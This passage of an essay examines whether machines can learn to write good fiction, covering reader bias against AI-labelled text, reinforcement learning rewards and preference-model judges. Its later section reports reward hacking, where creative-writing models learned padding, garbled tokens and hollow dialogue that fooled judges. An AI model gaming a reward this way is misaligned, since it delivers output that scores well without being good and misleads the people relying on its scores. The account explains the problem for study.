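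*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) compared Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, with GPT-4's own versions in 30 of those styles. People and language models chose which of two passages better matched the style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

| Labels on the two passages | 556 people | 13 language models |
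|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Among people, honest labels lowered the machine's score by 7.5 percentage points. That is about 52 points on the Elo scale, which chess programs gained in a year or a year and a half. If writing improved at a similar rate, this penalty would hardly change when machine prose caught up. The language models showed a much stronger bias against text labelled as AI than people did, perhaps because they had learned it from human writing.

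These experiments provide little evidence about Chiang's strongest claim. A paid volunteer's score for a short passage can't show whether a reader would be moved by a great novel after learning that a machine had produced it in an hour. The results also leave out people who refuse to open such a book.

### Training without an answer key

The technical objection is about taste and concerns the text. A machine improves quickly when it gets feedback on which of its attempts are better, and no program can reliably provide that feedback for novels.

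In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. For a problem with a known answer, the rule can be as simple as the one in *Writing-Zero* (2025):

reward = 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct answer, and −1 otherwise

A computer can apply this rule millions of times, and eloquence doesn't affect the result. OpenAI's models rose rapidly through the Codeforces ratings after this kind of training. A reliable check can also help a program surpass the people it learned from. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, then played against itself and used the wins and losses to find better moves than those in the records. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) points out, however, that stories have no correct answer to compare with.

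Human readers are too slow to supply the rewards themselves. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), models trained to write software made 256 attempts per update for up to 500 updates, or up to 128,000 attempts in all. Reading 128,000 novels at ten hours each would take 1.28 million hours, or about 640 years of full-time work.

Li and colleagues' method raised a small model's average score on three programming benchmarks from 21 to 34. They also tested a variant in which a language model judged the answers used to select practice tasks, instead of a program that ran them. The score then reached only 25, so changing task selection alone removed about two thirds of the gain.

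### Judges that predict readers' choices

The usual substitute for a check is a preference model, a program that learns to predict which of two texts people will prefer. Developers hope that judging is easier than writing, as it seems to be for people, many of whom can recognise a good novel but couldn't write one. The model gives texts A and B the scores *a* and *b*, and training adjusts the scores to fit readers' actual choices through the formula:

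probability that a reader prefers A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

This is the Elo formula in different units, with texts as the players and readers deciding which one wins. The reward in *RLMR* (2025) combines a preference model trained on 200,000 human choices with a second model that gives credit only if a story follows every explicit instruction. *Rewarding Creativity* uses a judge that explains its verdict, and *Writing-Zero* uses one that criticises two texts and compares them.

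These judges have become moderately accurate. The best preference model in *LitBench* (2025) agreed with people on 78% of story pairs, but only about 60% of the time on newly generated stories. The models in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), which learned from edits, reached 74% on that paper's own benchmark. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) set the harder task of finding the preferred story among four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, and a model that Xia and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs reached 75.0%.

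A judge that is accurate on one test may not be accurate on another. The edit-trained judge from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* scored 24% on the four-story test, slightly worse than guessing. Xia and colleagues also found that existing preference models tended to favour machine stories over human ones, so a model trained on their rewards would learn to write more like a machine. Xia and colleagues' own model may share some of this bias, because human-written stories contributed to only about 46,000 of its training pairs, by their figures. For the rest, a language model picked the better of two machine-written stories.

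Disagreement among readers also limits how well any judge can predict their opinions. General readers in the fine-tuning study agreed about quality only slightly more often than they would by chance. Experts agreed much more, so a judge could in principle learn their taste, but expert judgments are scarce and expensive.

### When a model learns to please the judge

A mediocre judge can still be useful. Suppose the quality of a machine's stories follows a bell curve, and the judge's errors are independent and vary as widely as quality does. The judge will then pick the better of two stories 75% of the time, about as often as the preference models do. It will rate its favourite of 1,000 stories about 4.6 standard deviations above average in quality. Half of that apparent advantage is error, so the true figure will be about 2.3, which is still much better than a typical story.

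Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one story in 1,000 contains a trick that makes the judge rate it far too highly. A batch of ten stories has about a 1% chance of containing the trick, so a small test will probably miss it. In a batch of 10,000, the trick is almost certain to appear and get the top rating. Reinforcement learning searches through many attempts and makes the highest-rated ones more common, so the model can learn to use the trick in every story, which researchers call reward hacking.

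*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists tricks that appeared while a model practised creative writing, and the penalties added to counter them. By step 10 of training, characters were exchanging lines that sounded profound but contradicted or merely repeated one another. By step 15, garbled words and stray foreign-language characters were appearing mid-sentence. At step 25, the list gained a penalty for stories that ran well past 2,000 words with needless extra scenes. A later penalty covers repeated epilogues that restate the theme, apparently because the model had found another way to make stories too long.

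A model can develop similar faults when it is trained on its own judgments of its stories. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a small model trained this way began inserting stray non-English tokens into its stories, and its score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6. A different training scheme, which compared stories in pairs and introduced the judging criteria in stages, lowered the score to 7.5. Better training can therefore reduce a known fault, but less repetition doesn't make a story good. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* reports that its improved texts are still far from expert quality.

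Fine-tuning on an admired author needs no judge. Every word in the author's books gives the model a definite target, which helps explain how an existing model could overtake trained writers at imitation so cheaply. But this training rewards resemblance, so it penalizes departures from the author's style even when they make the book better. Machines may therefore match good authors this way well before they can improve on them.

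The best reply to the objection is that human writers also learn without an answer key. They read books they admire, try things out and listen to editors who often disagree, and some of them become very good. Good writing can therefore be learned without an answer key, but the lack of one may make learning much slower than in mathematics or programming.

A company with a popular reading app could collect a rougher signal by recording where people stop reading. A model trained on it would learn to write books that people finish, which aren't necessarily good books. Even this signal would accumulate only as fast as people read. Faster computers could produce more novels for them to try, but finding out whether a reader finishes one would still take hours.
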